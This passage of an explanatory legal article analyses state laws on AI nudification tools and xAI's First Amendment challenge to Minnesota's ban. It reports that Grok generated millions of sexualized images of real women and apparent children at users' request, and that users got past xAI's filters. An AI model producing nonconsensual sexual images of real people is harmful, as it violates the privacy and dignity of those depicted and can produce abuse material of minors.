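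Treating the owner as having disclosed the image largely solves Kelley's problem, since a victim does not have to show that the customer passed it on. She can claim her actual losses or choose a fixed award of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the owner acted with malice. A customer who keeps the image to himself is still not liable. DeepSwap, a face-swapping site, might escape liability by arguing that pornography is only one of its uses.

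The legislature also declared that the part of the law covering these services only restates existing California law. That should help Chiu, who sued a year earlier under the section's previous version.

The law also takes a new approach to the companies that keep a nudification service running, such as its web host or payment processor, because the main offenders are often "anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof" (too poor or too well hidden to pay), according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A victim or a prosecutor can send evidence to such a company. If the company does not stop supplying the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. Internet providers are not liable for merely carrying the traffic.

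Chiu has tried this approach on app stores. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that searches for "nudify" and "undress" in Apple's and Google's stores still turned up such apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). In July Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). Apple then removed several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). If the dispute reached court, the companies could invoke Section 230, since other people made the apps. The California law expressly exempts conduct that Section 230 protects.

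The three states' laws on tools differ in several ways that matter to an owner:

| | Minnesota's ban | California's A.B. 621 | Texas's H.B. 581 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any service that can nudify, unless doing so takes skill | Services whose primary purpose is sexual deepfakes | Public tools for making sexual images of recognizable people |
| If the person depicted consents | Still illegal | Legal, with written proof | Legal, if users' ages are checked |
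| If the owner uses filters | No stated exemption | No stated exemption | Exempt, if the terms of use also prohibit the images |
| Other companies | Advertisers and promoters liable | Suppliers presumed liable after 30 days' notice | Search engines and cloud providers generally exempt |
| Largest penalty owed to the public | $500,000 per access, download or use | $50,000 per violation | $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access |

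MultiState described Minnesota's law in June 2026 as the first outright ban in the country. Its breadth matters most for general-purpose chatbots. xAI could argue in a California court that its chatbot, Grok, exists mainly to do other things, and it could qualify for the Texas exemption by prohibiting and filtering sexual images of real people. Neither defense is available under Minnesota's ban, so xAI had much more reason to challenge that law than California's or Texas's.

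## xAI's challenge and the First Amendment

xAI did not build Grok Imagine, its image generator, as a nudification app. In its complaint, the company describes people using it to make coloring pages and restore family photographs. But Minnesota's ban covers general-purpose tools too. The exemption for skilled work is unlikely to help xAI either, because the company told the court that it designed the tool "so that anyone can use it". The Minnesota Attorney General quoted that line in his brief of August 14, 2026.

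xAI already faced other lawsuits over Grok's images. Five children have brought a class action alleging that users turned their photographs into child pornography. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, has set aside $500 million for possible losses from pending cases, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*.

### The estimate of 3 million sexualized images

Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

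The most widely quoted estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk had sued the CCDH, a nonprofit, in 2023 over its research on X, but a judge dismissed the suit. For the estimate, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. Its researchers, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They found 101 sexualized images of children, then scaled both counts up to the full 4.6 million.

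A sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the 65% figure precise. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging who looks like a child could add more error.

The bigger limitation is the definition of a sexualized image. The researchers counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The 3 million therefore includes bikini pictures as well as fake nudes, and it does not distinguish people who had consented from those who had not. Nobody can tell from it how many images would have violated Minnesota's ban, although a realistic fake that put a clothed woman in a bikini probably would have.

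Other counts support the general scale. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or 41% of its posts. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. It also estimated that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a figure that includes 18-year-olds and fully dressed children.

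X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and later said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website. Maye Quade had introduced her bill ten months before the surge, so the surge did not prompt it. But RAINN gave the 3 million figure to a Minnesota House committee in March 2026, a month before the House passed the ban.

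### Whether the ban regulates speech

How closely a court examines the ban depends on whether it restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most laws fail this test. If the ban burdens speech only for other reasons, the court applies intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law advances a substantial interest that would be served less effectively without it, and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

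xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" and wants strict scrutiny. The state's lawyers reply that the ban regulates a tool. They point out that xAI itself describes Grok Imagine as a "tool" and a "product", and they borrow an analogy from a federal appeals court, which compared software for breaking copyright locks to lock picks. Selling lock picks to people who break into bookstores is not a form of expression just because there are books inside.

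The analogy doesn't fit this law very well. A lock pick opens the bookstore whatever the books are about, whereas the nudification ban depends on what the finished picture shows. Grok may edit a photo of a senator to add a hat, but not to make him appear nude. The state's lawyers answer that a law's purpose decides whether it is content-based, and that this one aims to prevent harm, not to suppress ideas. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is benign. The Court has since allowed some laws that require officials to read the speech in question, which supports the state's position somewhat, but xAI still seems to have the better argument on this point.

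The ban could survive strict scrutiny. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's "revenge porn" law under that test in *State v. Casillas* (2020), but that law punishes people who intentionally share an image without consent, and it has exceptions. The nudification ban requires neither intent nor sharing, and it applies even when the person depicted consented.

#### Whose speech is at stake

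The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own to protect. It says Grok's users create the images and xAI only supplies the software, so the company would have to rely on its users' rights. A company can sometimes do that when it claims a law is too broad, but its interests must match those of the people whose rights it asserts. The state's lawyers say xAI's interests don't match its users' here, because xAI forbids users to nudify real people, bans those who do and has sued some of them.

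That reply is good when users want to make fake nudes of their coworkers, but much weaker when they want to show a politician in swimming trunks. The ban covers some images of the second kind, which xAI says are legitimate, and the company and its users share an interest in making them.

### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI's first complaint is that the definition of "intimate part", which a Senate committee borrowed from the criminal code, covers pictures with no nudity in them. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state's lawyers did not deny that the ban covers swimwear. They argued that it protects people's choice about what to show in a given picture: a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo has made that choice, and a fully dressed man whom an app puts in a Speedo has not. They added that the Minnesota Supreme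 Court could interpret the definition more narrowly.

The privacy argument has some force, especially for a woman who finds a realistic fake picture of herself in a bikini. But it applies just as well to a fake of her drunk or kissing a stranger, which the ban does not cover. It also does not explain why the legislature needed a list of body parts that includes the inner thigh.

#### Satire and consent

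The ban has no exception for satire, journalism, art or medicine, whereas the federal crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover matters of public concern. Klasfeld reported that the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had expressed concerns about the ban's reach.

The state's lawyers answered that the realism requirement "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody mistakes a parody for fact. They also said that anyone who wants an image of a shirtless strongman can make it in Photoshop, since the ban doesn't cover work that takes skill.

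*Kohls* gives some support to the first answer, because the Eighth Circuit held that a video labeled as parody was not a deepfake under the election law. But the test under the nudification ban is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, not whether the scene really happened. A viewer could understand that a picture is a joke and still believe that the chest is the politician's. The second answer would allow satire only from people who know how to use Photoshop, and the state's lawyers did not explain why a joke is more harmful when it takes less skill to make.

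On consent, xAI's lawyer Robert Dunn told the court that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reported. The state's lawyers replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. They also cited research finding that about 95% of manipulated images are sexually explicit and nonconsensual.

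Minnesota makes no exception for consent, while California lets an app's owner avoid liability with the depicted person's express written consent. Under strict scrutiny, xAI can point to California's rule as a less restrictive option, and Minnesota would have to show that it would not work as well. Minnesota's best argument for ignoring consent is that an app cannot easily check whether the woman in a photo has agreed, and a man who wants a fake of her has a strong reason to lie.

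#### Users who get past the filters

xAI also objects that it is liable whenever a user defeats its safeguards, whatever it knew and however hard it tried to stop them. In its complaint, the company said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed.

The state's lawyers used the same numbers against xAI, arguing that if the company can count the illegal images, it can do more to prevent them. At the August hearing, Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble said that terms of service were not enough while users could still generate the images. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because no filter catches everything. A company with an excellent filter would face the same maximum penalty per image as a site that advertises undressing. The legislature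 could have protected companies that have reasonable safeguards, as Texas did.

#### The harm of an image nobody shares

The state's lawyers wrote that xAI "openly concedes" that Minnesota's interest is compelling, but in the passage they quoted, xAI acknowledged only a "legitimate interest" in prohibiting the *dissemination* of fake nudes without consent. Elsewhere, xAI argued that the state's interest is different when nobody shares the image.

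xAI says Minnesota could rely on its 2023 law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act instead of banning the tool. The state replies that both deal with images only after someone has made them, that a victim may never see the image, and that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The Minnesota women's experience supports the state here. They knew who had made the images and still had no claim.

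In a footnote, the state's lawyers also argued that Grok disseminates every image it delivers to the user who requested it. This argument could weaken the state's case, because if delivery to a customer counts as dissemination, the 2023 law may already apply to some nudification services, and the state has less need for the new one. The state would still need the new law to reach owners who did not know that the person depicted had not consented.

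#### The burden of a facial challenge

xAI has brought a facial challenge, which means that it attacks the ban as written. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it must show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A few awkward examples are not enough.

This is probably the state's strongest argument. Minnesota can clearly ban obscene images and sexual images of real children, and xAI's own reports suggest that users have made many of them. xAI gave no figures for the lawful pictures that the ban would block. The ban does not cover several of xAI's examples, such as coloring pages and advertisements for candles.

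The hard cases are realistic fakes of real adults in swimwear or underwear, made without their consent. These images are usually not obscene, and *Casillas* involved much more explicit pictures. If the First Amendment protects these fakes, xAI may be able to show that the law has many unconstitutional applications, since the CCDH's count suggests that people make many such images. If the state may ban them as invasions of privacy, xAI's challenge rests mostly on satire and images of consenting adults, which may not be enough to invalidate the whole law.

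xAI's lawyers have suggested a narrower version. They say Minnesota should use the definitions in its 2023 law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. That would remove the swimsuit problem while leaving explicit fakes illegal.

### The Justice Department's filing

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest that supported xAI's case but took no position on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, which already addresses many of the same harms more narrowly. It also warned that differing state rules could slow the AI industry, and wrote that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures".

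The filing fits the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join another xAI lawsuit, against Colorado, the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Klasfeld noted that Musk is Trump's biggest donor and questioned whether the Minnesota filing was a favor to him.

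The department's policy argument does little to help xAI in court. A state law can go further than federal law without being unconstitutional, the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state laws on these images in force, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The comparison with narrower federal laws helps xAI more, because it supports the company's claim that Minnesota had less restrictive options.

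### The rulings so far

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for emergency relief two days later. District Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order on July 31, the day before the ban took effect. In his *Order* (Frank, 2026), he cited *Kohls* and wrote that waiting nearly three months after the law was signed "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked the two sides to agree on a temporary arrangement while he considered the case, but they could not.

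Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. To get one, xAI had to show irreparable harm, which usually means harm that money cannot repair later. Frank found that xAI had not shown this and wrote that a company that really feared such harm "would have acted more quickly", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest favored the state. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

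By then xAI had changed Grok for users in Minnesota. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), the company said it had disabled nudification there and added other state-specific restrictions, and it reported that moderation of Minnesota users' image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10%. Both sides can use the change in their arguments. If xAI can switch the feature off in one state, complying cannot be very difficult. But some of the extra prompts that Grok now refuses may be lawful, which is the kind of lost speech that xAI is complaining about. The change is also a little awkward for xAI because the company says it already prohibited nudification everywhere. It may have blocked only images that its own rules allowed but Minnesota bans, or its rules may not have been working.

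xAI appealed on September 4, and Frank soon refused to block enforcement during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on September 9. The Eighth Circuit granted that request on October 2. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

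The order was somewhat surprising. In *Kohls* the same court had upheld the denial of an injunction because of delay, and in another 2026 case, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, it held that a judge may not presume irreparable harm just because a case involves the First Amendment. The judges may have thought that three months was a reasonable time to prepare a lawsuit, while Franson's sixteen months was too long. Courts normally consider whether the party asking for an injunction is likely to win, so the order is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI. It is not a decision on the merits, and no court is known to have decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

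### Who the October order protects

The appeals court's order probably protects only xAI, although MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) described it as putting the law on hold, which suggests that Minnesota cannot enforce the law against anyone. Frank described xAI's original motion as a request to bar enforcement "against xAI", and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot give relief broader than the plaintiffs need. If the order is that narrow, Ellison can still seek penalties from a site like DeepSwap.

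Victims can probably still bring lawsuits, including against xAI. The company's lawsuit names only Ellison, and an injunction against him does not normally bind private citizens who sue on their own. A woman whose photo a Grok user nudified after August 1 could ask a Minnesota court for damages while the appeal continues. xAI could raise the same First Amendment objections in its defense, so a state judge might rule on them before the federal courts do.
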